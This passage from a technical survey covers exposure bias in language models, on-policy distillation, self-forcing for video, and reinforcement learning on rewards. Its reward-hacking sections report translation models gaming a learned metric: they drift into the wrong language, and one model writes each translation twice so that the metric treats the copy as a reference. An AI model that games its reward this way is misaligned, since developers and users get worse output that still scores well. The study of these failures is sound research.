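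The mathematics allows this, but a falling probability for the whole sequence does not show that the model's next-token predictions are getting worse, which is what matters for a language model. Suppose the data are tosses of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, and the model is a fair coin. After 50,000 tosses, a typical sequence from the model is about 500 million times less probable under the data than a typical sequence of real tosses, yet the model's probability for each toss is still off by only one percentage point. Next-token predictions can get worse, as the same commenter found in a chess game with GPT-4, which played legal moves for about 30 moves, then lost track of the pieces and suggested three illegal ones.

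An external checker makes recovery much more reliable. Miranda's example is the proof checker Lean, which accepts or rejects each step of a proof, so the model can discard a bad step and try again. This helps even if all three of LeCun's assumptions hold. With an error rate of 1% per token, a single attempt at a 10,000-token proof succeeds with a probability of about $2\times10^{-44}$. If the checker can test each block of 100 tokens separately, a block passes 37% of the time and needs 2.7 attempts on average, so the whole proof takes about 27,000 tokens.

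Reasoning models, which write long working before they answer, often correct themselves without a checker. If each token had a 0.1% chance of introducing an unrecoverable error, only one in 22,000 chains of 10,000 tokens would end correctly, and current models do far better than that on many hard problems. Their success alone doesn't prove that they recover from errors, because a model that never recovered but had an error rate of 0.007% per token would also get half of such chains right. The two explanations predict different curves of success against length. Miranda proposes fitting both curves to the results of a trained model with a checker, but his post includes no measurements.

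## On-policy distillation and training on generated video, 2023 to 2026

Engineers began training large language models on their own prefixes while researchers were still disputing how much harm exposure bias does. Some use reinforcement learning, which scores whole outputs, and others use on-policy distillation, which compares the model with a stronger one after every token.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, usually larger model, the teacher. In ordinary distillation, the student trains on text it did not write. The engineer either fine-tunes it on the teacher's answers or trains it to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on existing text. In use, however, the student has to continue its own text, like a model trained with teacher forcing (a term unrelated to teacher models).

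### A teacher that can continue any prefix

DAgger needs an expert that can label any prefix. Unlike a reference text, a teacher model can do this, because it assigns a probability to every possible next token after any prefix. After "the ship ship", the teacher cannot remove the repeated word, but it can give "left" a high probability and "the", the target in scheduled sampling, a low one. Labeling with a teacher also takes far less computation than SEARN's completions, because one pass over a finished answer gives the teacher's predictions at every position.

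Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, built on this idea and on DAgger. Their method, generalised knowledge distillation (GKD), works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the student on ordinary data until it writes adequate answers.
2. For each batch of inputs, let the student sample its own answers with probability $\lambda$. Otherwise, take answers from a fixed data set.
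3. Run both models over these answers and record their next-token distributions at every position.
4. Measure the divergence between the two distributions at each position, and average it over the answer.
5. Adjust the student's weights to reduce this average, treating the sampled text as fixed.
6. Repeat from step 2 with the updated student.

Ordinary distillation is the case $\lambda=0$, and with $\lambda=1$ the student trains only on its own prefixes. Step 5 treats the text as fixed, so the update ignores how new weights would change the prefixes the student writes. Agarwal and colleagues chose this simplification because it makes training stable and saves computation.

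### Forward and reverse KL at each token

Let $T$ be the teacher, $Q$ the student and $w$ a prefix that the student wrote, such as "the ship ship". The loss on the next token can be the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(T(\cdot\mid w)\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid w))$, or the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(Q(\cdot\mid w)\,\|\,T(\cdot\mid w))$.

| Next token | Teacher | Student | Log of student's probability over teacher's |
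|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.7 | 0.2 | −1.25 |
| sank | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.69 |
| the | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.95 |

The forward KL is 0.82 and the reverse KL is 1.04. The reverse KL is the average of the last column, weighted by the student's probabilities, so sampling one token from the student and looking up its probability under the teacher gives an estimate of it. The estimate is noisy, because it is 1.95 if the sampled token is "the" and −1.25 if it is "left".

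The reverse KL at each step, summed over the student's own prefixes, equals $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,T)$ for whole texts, by the same step-by-step split as the forward KL. Huszár wanted to use this objective but could not compute it with human writing as the target. A teacher model makes it computable because it gives a probability for any text the student writes. The student therefore learns the teacher's distribution, including the teacher's faults.

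In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2024) minimise this divergence over whole sequences with a policy gradient, as REINFORCE does. They argue that a small student can't reproduce everything a large teacher might write, so the mode-seeking reverse KL suits it better than the forward KL. Unlike GKD's update, this gradient accounts for the effect of early tokens on later prefixes. Agarwal and colleagues consider GKD simpler and more stable, since MiniLLM needs extra techniques against noisy gradients, reward hacking and a bias in output length.

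### Gains over ordinary distillation

Agarwal and colleagues tested GKD with T5 models, a family of transformers from Google. The teacher had about 3 billion parameters and the students 77, 250 and 800 million. Averaged over the three students, the gain over the starting model from on-policy training was 2.1 times the gain from ordinary distillation in summarisation, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in arithmetic. Some of the gains were small in absolute terms. In translation, the smallest student scored 25.6 BLEU before distillation, compared with 28 for the teacher.

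The method also needed less data. The smallest student, trained this way on 5% of the news articles without their human-written summaries, outperformed the same model trained by ordinary distillation on all the articles with their summaries.

The researchers also varied the share of student-written answers while keeping the loss the same. On translation, training on student-written answers alone gave the best results. On arithmetic, accuracy generally rose as the share increased beyond a quarter. This is better evidence about exposure bias than the scheduled sampling experiments provide, because the targets after a mistake are no longer misaligned. It is still not conclusive, because some of the gain may come from more varied training data. The student samples new answers throughout training, whereas the fixed arithmetic set had only about 5,300 worked solutions.

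The best divergence depended on the task. Reverse KL was much better than forward KL for training the student to follow general instructions. In summarisation, the choice of divergence mattered under plain sampling but hardly at all with greedy decoding, and summaries became less varied as the loss moved closer to reverse KL. In translation, divergences between forward and reverse KL did best.

### Cost compared with reinforcement learning

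In 2025, the developers of Alibaba's Qwen3 models compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, starting both from a student that had already gone through ordinary distillation. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reproduces their results on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
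|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better scores with a tenth of the computation, but it requires a teacher that has already been trained to do the task well. The saving therefore applies to each student trained once that teacher exists.

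The company Thinking Machines Lab repeated the experiment with an eight-billion-parameter student. Fine-tuning on 400,000 teacher-written solutions brought the student to 60% on AIME 2024, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. By extrapolating a learning curve, the company's researchers estimate that ordinary distillation would need about two million solutions to reach the same score, which would take 9 times as much computation, or 30 times if the teacher must also write the solutions.

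They attribute the saving to more feedback, since reinforcement learning gives one score for a whole answer, while a teacher scores every token. Training can also start before the student has finished an answer, since the loss at each position depends only on the text so far.

On-policy distillation has trouble teaching new facts. If the student gives a token almost no probability, it almost never samples it, so training with the reverse KL doesn't raise that probability. The researchers therefore start with ordinary fine-tuning, which can introduce new tokens, and then use on-policy distillation. REINFORCE has the same difficulty with words that the model ranks low.

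### Merging specialists into released models

By 2026, developers used on-policy distillation in training many released models, often to combine skills rather than to compress a larger model. A model that learns mathematics, programming and tool use in successive stages of reinforcement learning tends to lose some of its earlier skills in the later stages. Developers therefore train a separate specialist for each field and distil them all into one student. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that the specialists are usually the same size as the student.

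The Chinese company DeepSeek describes its procedure in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its engineers fine-tune each specialist and train it with reinforcement learning. In earlier models they had then used reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks, but for V4 they replaced this stage entirely with on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers. The loss is a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences:

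$$L=\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,T_i).$$

Most earlier systems estimated the reverse KL from the sampled token alone. DeepSeek's engineers found these estimates noisy and often unstable in training, so they compute the divergence over the whole vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Because storing that many numbers for every position and teacher is impractical, they store the output of the teacher's last layer and compute the scores from it during training. In the larger V4 model, a layer outputs 7,168 numbers per position.

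*Motif 3* (2026) uses the estimate from the sampled token, although its training software supports full distributions. It routes each example to one of seven specialist teachers and uses only the probability that the specialist gives to the token the student wrote. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reduces the signal to +1 if the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does, and −1 if lower. In the ship example, "left" and "sank" get +1 and "the" gets −1. This method performed about as well as the reverse KL or better, so the size of the gap between the two probabilities may matter little.

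Hugging Face lists several other users of on-policy distillation. Xiaomi introduced the name of the multi-teacher method with MiMo-V2-Flash, and NVIDIA uses more than ten specialist teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Zhipu trains GLM-5 to match an earlier version of itself, to recover skills lost during reinforcement learning. Cursor uses its programming model Composer 2.5 as its own teacher. The teacher copy receives a hint about the desired behaviour, and the student learns to behave the same way without it.

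*GRAFT* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar teacher for models that plan a sequence of software tools. The teacher sees both the correct sequence and the student's, so it can use the reference while still responding to any errors the student makes.

The widespread use of on-policy distillation is only weak evidence that exposure bias is a serious problem. According to Hugging Face, the laboratories all justify the method by its dense feedback, meaning a training signal for every token. This would be an advantage over reinforcement learning even if a model's own prefixes did not harm its predictions, because both methods train on those prefixes.

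### When the teacher reads the student's mistakes

On-policy distillation uses the teacher's predictions on text that only the student would write. The teacher's probabilities may be poor when that text is unlike anything in its training, a problem that Bing Wang, Shaotian Yan and colleagues call "reversed exposure bias" in *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026). In ordinary distillation, the student instead learns to continue text that only the teacher would write.

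Bing Wang's group tested two large teachers, one of them Qwen3-32B, with a four-billion-parameter student. The student consistently gave the tokens in its own reasoning higher probabilities than the teacher did. The group concludes that the teacher mostly suppresses tokens and rarely encourages any. But this pattern can arise even with a perfect teacher. The average log-ratio of student to teacher probabilities on tokens that the student samples is the reverse KL, which is never negative, so a student that differs from its teacher will on average give its own tokens higher log-probabilities than the teacher does.

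They also compared the teacher's next-token distribution after the student's reasoning with its distribution after reasoning it had written itself. The divergence between the two grew steadily with the length of the text, and the same comparison for the student showed similar growth. This is suggestive, but two correct solutions that take different routes would also have different next tokens.

A more direct test is to have the teacher complete the student's partial solutions. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) did this with a teacher of 4 billion parameters and a student of 0.6 billion. As the student's part grew longer, the teacher's accuracy fell quickly toward the student's own, so a strong model often fails to correct a bad partial solution.

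An example from Thinking Machines Lab suggests why. A question asks how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan, and the answer is zero because they melt. The student treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher, which could solve the problem, gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the text before it, so the teacher's predictions at that point contained no information about the mistake.

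### Backtracking to the last good step

Bing Wang's group proposes a remedy that lets the student make mistakes but keeps the teacher from continuing them:

1. The student writes a solution step by step. After each step, the teacher scores it by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the step's tokens.
2. The algorithm compares the score with a threshold, $\gamma_0 e^{-\alpha H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the teacher's own prediction for the step and $\gamma_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants.
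3. If the score falls below the threshold, the algorithm looks back for the step where the score dropped most sharply from an acceptable level.
4. The teacher writes a new continuation from just before that step.
5. The training text keeps the student's faulty steps, adds a transition and then gives the teacher's correction.

The threshold is lower where the teacher's prediction is uncertain, since several next steps may then be acceptable. With $\gamma_0=0.8$ and $\alpha=1$, the threshold is 0.8 at zero entropy and 0.29 at an entropy of 1. Looking back matters because a false premise may not produce a visible contradiction until several steps later.

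The student then trains by ordinary fine-tuning on these texts, which contain its own errors followed by a recovery. This resembles Tsung and Cottrell's 1994 remedy, which added training examples that start away from the desired curve and return to it. On reasoning tasks, this more complicated procedure gave a modest average improvement of about 3% with two teachers and three students.

### Early and late tokens

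If the teacher's guidance gets worse further into the student's text, later tokens should be less useful for training. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* tests this by applying the loss to only part of each answer. The student learned about as well from the first 30% of the tokens as from all of them, but learned almost nothing from the last 30%.

The teacher's guidance may be worse late in an answer, or it may be good but come too late to change the outcome, as with the ice cubes. An experiment that trains on one part of the answer at a time cannot show which explanation is right.

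The researchers explain the effect through the ratio of the teacher's probability for the prefix to the student's. In their derivation, this ratio determines how much weight each token should get, and it tends to fall as the text gets longer. It falls even when the two models' predictions are nearly identical, like those of the fair coin and the slightly biased one in the dispute over compounding errors. A low ratio late in a text therefore doesn't show that the teacher's next-token predictions are bad there.

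Using the ratio directly as a weight did not work well. Training got worse with a large exponent on the ratio, and an exponent small enough to be safe gave about the same result as no weights. The version that worked replaces it with a simpler quantity. Let $a_k$ be the difference between the teacher's and the student's log-probability for token $k$. The weight of token $t$ in an answer of $n$ tokens is

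$$1-\frac{\sum_{k<t}|a_k|}{\sum_{k<n}|a_k|},$$

which starts at 1 and falls to 0, faster where the two models disagree more.

The 30-billion-parameter teacher scored 62.8% on AIME 2025, and the four-billion-parameter student started at 21.4%. After ten steps, the student reached 42.4% with standard on-policy distillation and 49.3% with the weights. By the end of training, the scores were 48.0% and 49.7%. The paper's abstract highlights the 6.9-point gain at ten steps, but the final gain was 1.7 points, so the weights mainly make training faster.

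Training also left the student far from its teacher. In a test with the 0.6-billion-parameter student, the average divergence per token fell by only about 20% before the student stopped improving.

### Unreliable and unsuitable teachers

A teacher can also be wrong from the first token. Reverse KL pushes the student toward the teacher's preferred answer, and pushes hard when the teacher is confident, even if that answer is wrong. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) therefore checks the teacher's answers to a prompt before using the teacher for training on that prompt. The method beat standard on-policy distillation in all six single-subject tests, which covered mathematics, programming and instruction following with two student sizes. The checks ran on teacher hardware that would otherwise have been idle, raising its utilisation from 9.8% to 78.9% in one run.

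*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, identifies two further conditions for success. The teacher and student must reason in compatible ways, and the teacher must have abilities that the student has not already encountered in training. A higher-scoring teacher can fail to meet one or both conditions.

### Mixing hard and soft labels

Student-written prefixes may not be the only way to reduce exposure bias. In *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026), Guanghui Wang, Kaiwen Lv Kacuila and colleagues keep the teacher's prefixes and change the targets. A soft label is the teacher's whole next-token distribution, and a hard label is one token sampled from it. Averaged over unlimited samples, both give the same loss up to a constant, so soft labels should differ only in having less noise.

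In their experiments, however, a weighted sum of the two losses consistently gave better students than soft labels alone. It also gave a worse match to the teacher on the teacher's own text. They explain the difference by splitting the student's error on its own text into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[\ell(w)]}_{\text{error on its own prefixes}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w\sim T}[\ell(w)]}_{\text{error on the teacher's prefixes}}+\;\text{exposure bias},$$

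where $\ell(w)$ is the soft-label loss after prefix $w$. He and colleagues had measured exposure bias as a ratio of these two errors, and Guanghui Wang's group defines it as the difference. With a student of three billion parameters and a teacher of seven billion, hard labels raised the error on the teacher's prefixes but lowered the exposure bias by more.

To explain why, they prove an upper bound on the exposure bias:

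$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim T}\Big[\sum_v\kappa(v\mid w)\,\big|Q(v\mid w)-T(v\mid w)\big|+C\Big(\sum_v\big|Q(v\mid w)-T(v\mid w)\big|\Big)^2\Big].$$

The constant $C$ does not depend on the prefix. $\kappa(v\mid w)$ measures how much the student's later error grows if we force the token $v$ after $w$ and let the teacher generate everything else. Its role is similar to that of DAgger's $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the cost, but it has a separate value for each token and prefix.

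They call a position a "bridge" if the total of $\kappa$ over all tokens is high and a "garden" if it is low. Writing a minus sign instead of a plus in a calculation ruins what follows, while writing "great" instead of "excellent" in a conversation usually does no harm. If the student gives the minus sign and "great" each 0.05 too much probability, and their $\kappa$ values are 8 and 0.1, the first term of the bound grows by 0.4 at the bridge and 0.005 at the garden. They argue that hard labels are safer at bridges because they concentrate the student's probability on one token, while soft labels preserve the variety that gardens allow.

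Some methods adjust the label mixture to the prefix, for example by the teacher's confidence. Across seven teacher-student pairs, they beat on-policy distillation on reasoning and programming tests and needed 9.7 times less computation to train. This conflicts with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that student-written prefixes are better than fixed ones, although their study did not try mixed labels.

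The theory is less certain than the measurements. Lowering an upper bound on exposure bias does not guarantee that the bias itself falls. The advantage of hard labels on bridges depends on finite data and a limited student, because otherwise the two losses agree.

### Document search with a free oracle

Outside text generation, the right target after a mistake is sometimes known without a teacher, as in the document-search system of Qiu and colleagues. Their procedure discards the system's old searches every epoch, whereas DAgger accumulates them. If several passages are still missing, the loss leaves out all of them except the target, so the system is never penalised for finding another one first.

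To test recovery, Qiu and colleagues gave three versions of the system the same 3,403 partly finished searches and recorded how often each found a missing passage next.

| Wrong passages already in the query | Trained on correct prefixes | Own mistakes, collected once | Own mistakes, collected every epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 67.2% | 69.0% |
| One | 25.0% | 32.2% | 35.8% |
| Two or more | 14.5% | 25.1% | 29.2% |

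This system did not get worse at continuing correct prefixes, unlike the translation models that Korakakis and Vlachos trained with scheduled sampling. Its training still included some correct prefixes, and its targets after mistakes were also correct.

The share of questions for which the system found every needed passage within its first five results rose from 44.6% to 50.5%. Without further training, the share found within ten results also rose on two new sets of questions that needed longer searches, from 22.3% to 28.0% and from 24.3% to 34.7%. On the hardest questions, which needed four passages, the system found all four within five results less than 10% of the time, with or without training on its own mistakes.

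### Video that continues its own frames

Accumulating errors are easy to see in video. An autoregressive video model generates a few frames at a time, using its earlier frames as input. If it was trained only on real frames, small faults in colour or shape carry into later frames, and the picture often becomes oversaturated or distorted within seconds.

*Self Forcing*, which Xun Huang, Zhengqi Li and colleagues published in 2025, addresses this by generating whole videos during training. The model is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. Training works as follows:

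1. The model turns noise into the first group of frames in a few steps.
2. It stores its internal representation of these frames and generates the next group from it, exactly as it would in use.
3. When the clip is complete, a loss compares the distribution of generated clips with that of a pretrained video model or of real videos.
4. The gradient adjusts the weights, but passes through only one noise-removal step for each group of frames, which saves memory.

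One version of the loss approximates the reverse KL between the generated clips and the pretrained model's clips, so it closely resembles on-policy distillation. Because frames are continuous, the gradient can pass from the loss into the generated frames. It cannot pass into discrete tokens, as Huszár had pointed out for adversarial training.

Huang and colleagues started from Wan2.1, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters that generates all the frames of a clip together. Their version produced 17 frames a second on one GPU, compared with 0.8 for the original, and scored 84.3 on the video benchmark VBench, matching the original. CausVid, an earlier autoregressive model that runs at the same speed but was trained on noisy versions of real frames, scored 81.2.

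The pretrained teacher can only evaluate clips of about five seconds, so longer videos again take the student beyond the teacher's range. *Self-Forcing++*, which Justin Cui and colleagues published later in 2025, has the student generate a much longer video and applies the loss to short windows taken from it. The teacher therefore evaluates only about five seconds at a time, even late in a video that has begun to deteriorate. With this method, the student generated videos of up to four minutes and fifteen seconds.

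## Reinforcement learning on rewards in large language models, 2020 to 2026

On-policy distillation needs a teacher that already does the task well, but reinforcement learning needs only a score for each finished answer, so it can improve a model that has no better teacher. Since about 2020, developers have usually trained language models first by maximum likelihood and then by reinforcement learning on the models' own answers, the same order that MIXER used in 2015.

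The training stages before reinforcement learning still use teacher forcing. Pretraining is next-token prediction on existing text, and supervised fine-tuning also uses correct prefixes, as Gao and colleagues point out in their work on tool planning. The stages in Tencent's *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) are typical. Tencent pretrained a seven-billion-parameter translation model on general text, including 1.3 trillion tokens in 112 languages other than Chinese and English, and then on translation data. It fine-tuned the model on about 3 million translation pairs, then on 268,000 better ones, before starting reinforcement learning.

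The last stage of training, reinforcement learning on rewards, addresses both exposure bias and loss mismatch. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Keneshloo, Shi and colleagues, 2018) had proposed this for smaller networks. Like REINFORCE, this stage trains the model on its own prefixes and scores whole answers, so it needs no target token after a wrong prefix.

### Preferences and checks as rewards

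Some rewards come from human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give the better answer a higher score. If the scores are $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that people prefer the first answer is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}},$$

which is 0.73 for a difference of 1. The human judgements themselves are noisy. In two OpenAI studies, from 2020 and 2022, annotators agreed with each other on 68% and 72% of comparisons, according to Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*.

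Other rewards come from a program, called a verifier, that compares the model's answer with a known solution or runs its code against tests. Developers use these rewards mainly for mathematics and programming.

A common algorithm for both kinds is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024. It samples several answers to each prompt and computes a weight for each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers to a mathematics question are correct, and correct answers receive a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update raises the probability of answers with positive weights and lowers the probability of the others, with a limit on how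 far one batch can move the model. If all eight answers are right, or all wrong, the prompt contributes nothing.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

The expected reward is highest when the model always gives the single best answer. Korbak and colleagues point out that this collapse would occur even with a perfect reward. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model $Q_0$:

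$$J(Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0).$$

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies this objective to both preference-based and checkable rewards, since they differ only in the source of $r$. Practical algorithms such as GRPO only approximate the objective.

The optimum has a simple form, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Let $f(y)=Q_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and let $Z$ be the sum of $f(y)$ over all possible answers. Then $r(y)=\beta\ln\big(f(y)/Q_0(y)\big)$. Substituting this into the objective cancels $Q_0$:

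$$J(Q)=-\beta\sum_y Q(y)\ln\frac{Q(y)}{f(y)}=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,f/Z).$$

The first term does not depend on $Q$, and the KL is smallest, at zero, when

$$Q^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,Q_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The best model is the starting model with each answer reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's reward. Brian Ziebart derived the same form in 2010 for a uniform starting distribution, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

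The table works this out for a prompt with three possible answers.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Average reward | KL from starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | | |
| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Optimum, $\beta=1$ | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Optimum, $\beta=0.5$ | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| Optimum, no penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

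With $\beta=1$, the reweighted values are 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing them by their sum, 2.15, gives the probabilities. The objective is then 1.06 − 0.30, which is 0.77 when calculated from the unrounded values. The starting model scores 0.50, and a model that always gives answer C scores −0.30.

The constant $Z$ is a partition function, because it sums over whole answers. The optimum is therefore a globally normalised model, which a network with a softmax at every step can approximate through the equivalent next-token probabilities. Let $V(w)$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's completions of the prefix $w$. Then

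$$Q^*(v\mid w)=Q_0(v\mid w)\,\frac{V(wv)}{V(w)}.$$

This is the formula for constrained decoding with $V$ in place of the probability of a valid ending. Reinforcement learning uses samples to push the next-token probabilities toward the values the formula gives, without computing $V$ or $Z$.

The proof also shows that training minimises a reverse KL, the direction Huszár had recommended. The reverse KL is computable here because the target's probability for any text is known up to the constant $Z$, which does not affect the gradient.

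Solving the formula for the reward gives $r(y)=\beta\ln\big(Q^*(y)/Q_0(y)\big)+\beta\ln Z$, so $Z$ cancels in the difference between the rewards of two answers. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues used this in 2023 for direct preference optimisation, which fits the language model to human comparisons without a separate reward model. The method usually trains on stored answers instead of the model's current ones, so it does less to reduce exposure bias.

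### Why the gains are larger than they were on BLEU

Reinforcement learning added a few tenths of a BLEU point to strong translation models, but it added over 12 percentage points on competition mathematics in the Qwen3 experiment. The usual explanations for the difference are stronger starting models, more samples per prompt and better rewards.

The starting model and the number of samples matter because the algorithm can only reinforce answers that it samples. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, eight samples include a correct solution 57% of the time, and 64 samples almost always do. At a success rate of 0.1%, eight samples include a correct solution less than 1% of the time. Choshen and colleagues had found the same problem with words that a translation model ranks low.

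Experiments on translation give mixed evidence on whether stronger starting models gain more or less. In 2017, Edunov and colleagues found smaller gains for stronger models. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, found the opposite when they trained three large language models to translate among 101 languages, using only untranslated text and eight samples per sentence. The model that started at 13.8 on a version of BLEU gained 0.5 points, the one at 16.0 gained 1.0, and the one at 17.3 gained 2.2. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and these three also differ in ways other than strength.

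The difference between the two studies may come from the reward. Edunov's group rewarded similarity to reference translations that the model had already trained on. Kiegeland and Kreutzer concluded that this leaves the model little to learn. Liu and colleagues' reward adds information because it scores translations of sentences that have no reference. It combines MetricX, a neural network that estimates quality from the source and the translation, with a measure of how well the source and translated words match. Any output in the wrong language gets the minimum score.

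They also tested how much of the gain requires reinforcement learning. For each sentence they sampled 32 translations from the strongest starting model, kept the one with the highest reward, and fine-tuned the model on the selected translations by maximum likelihood. This gave 70% of the gain in BLEU, but only 36% of the gain on xCOMET, a neural metric that compares the output with a reference. Much of the benefit therefore comes from selecting good outputs, but repeated training on the current model's own samples adds to it. Reinforcement learning's larger advantage on xCOMET is harder to interpret, because training on one neural metric may also inflate scores on another.

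In a 2020 OpenAI study, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise forum posts. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on a learned reward to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. When the researchers used ROUGE instead of the reward model to select among sampled summaries, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level.

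### Quality falls while the learned reward rises

A learned reward only approximates human judgement, so loss mismatch reappears as a gap between the reward and what people want. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this gap in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then trained a language model to increase its score from a small reward model, and tracked how the large model scored the same language model's outputs.

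The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the large model's score followed the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. With $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, the score is 1.0 at $d=1$, peaks at 1.8 when $d$ is 4.5, and is back to zero at $d=12.2$. Larger reward models and more comparison data gave higher peaks. A stronger KL penalty did not improve true quality at a given distance from the starting model, so it worked much like stopping early.

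Under the reweighting formula, the trained reward grows in proportion to $d$ if rewards are normally distributed under the starting model. With a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average reward rises by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and the KL is $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$, so the gain is $\sqrt2\,\sigma d$. Korbak and colleagues mention that researchers had observed this linear growth and that their theory did not yet explain it. The formula does not predict the fall in true quality, because it contains only the trained reward.

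When Liu and colleagues used MetricX as the only reward, the share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 8% to 92%, because the metric does not account for which language the translation is in. MetricX can also take a reference translation as part of its input, and a small model with 500 million parameters learned to write every translation twice, so that the metric treated the copy as a reference.

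The next table shows how the repairs affected the strongest of the three models, whose reference translations average 62 tokens.

| Reward | Wrong language | Length in tokens | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 83 | 17.3 |
| MetricX alone | 92.4% | 40 | 2.4 |
| With language check | 4.0% | 79 | 13.0 |
| With language check and word matching | 4.4% | 65 | 19.5 |

With the language check alone, BLEU ended below its starting value because the model added material that was not in the source. This version scored slightly higher on xCOMET than the final one, 71.9 against 71.3, so a developer who relied on neural metrics would have chosen the worse system. In human comparisons on two language pairs, people preferred the final model's translations in 42% and 51% of cases and the original model's in 24% and 10%.

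### Learned metrics against human judges in 2025

Tencent trained its translation model with GRPO on two quality scores, one from the metric XCOMET-XXL and one from the language model DeepSeek-V3. It added a reward for correct terminology and a penalty for repetition, because repetitive outputs appeared late in training and could have made training collapse. Tencent entered the system in the 2025 competition of the Conference on Machine Translation. The organisers ranked systems automatically, using a smaller version of XCOMET and language models with instructions similar to DeepSeek-V3's, among other metrics, and placed Tencent's first in 30 of 31 language pairs.

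*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system ranked first in the automatic evaluation for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people also evaluated, but that human judges placed it joint first in only two. The table shows five of those 15 pairs, with human scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The ranks count the human translation as a competitor, and a range of ranks means that the judges' scores did not clearly separate those places.

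| Translation from English into | Human rank | Tencent's score | Best system's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Russian | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

When translating into Egyptian Arabic, systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead. Quality metrics are likely to miss this error because they usually receive no information about the target language. Liu and colleagues found this weakness in MetricX.

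Kocmi and colleagues say only that training on similar metrics may explain the discrepancy, and their data can't settle whether it does. Other systems that used metrics for training or for choosing among candidate translations also dropped when people judged them. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, had warned of a bias toward systems that use metrics to choose among candidates. But Tencent's system was also competing with much larger models, and human judges rated it best in ten language pairs among systems with at most 20 billion parameters. According to *EMNLP 2026*, the organisers planned to have people evaluate nearly every system in 2026 instead of using metrics to select systems for human evaluation.

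Training on a learned metric can still make translations better. In *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2025) adapted direct preference optimisation to use a quality model in place of human preferences, and human evaluation confirmed that the translations improved. The metric's own score is a poor measure of how large the improvement is.

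### Errors in checkable rewards

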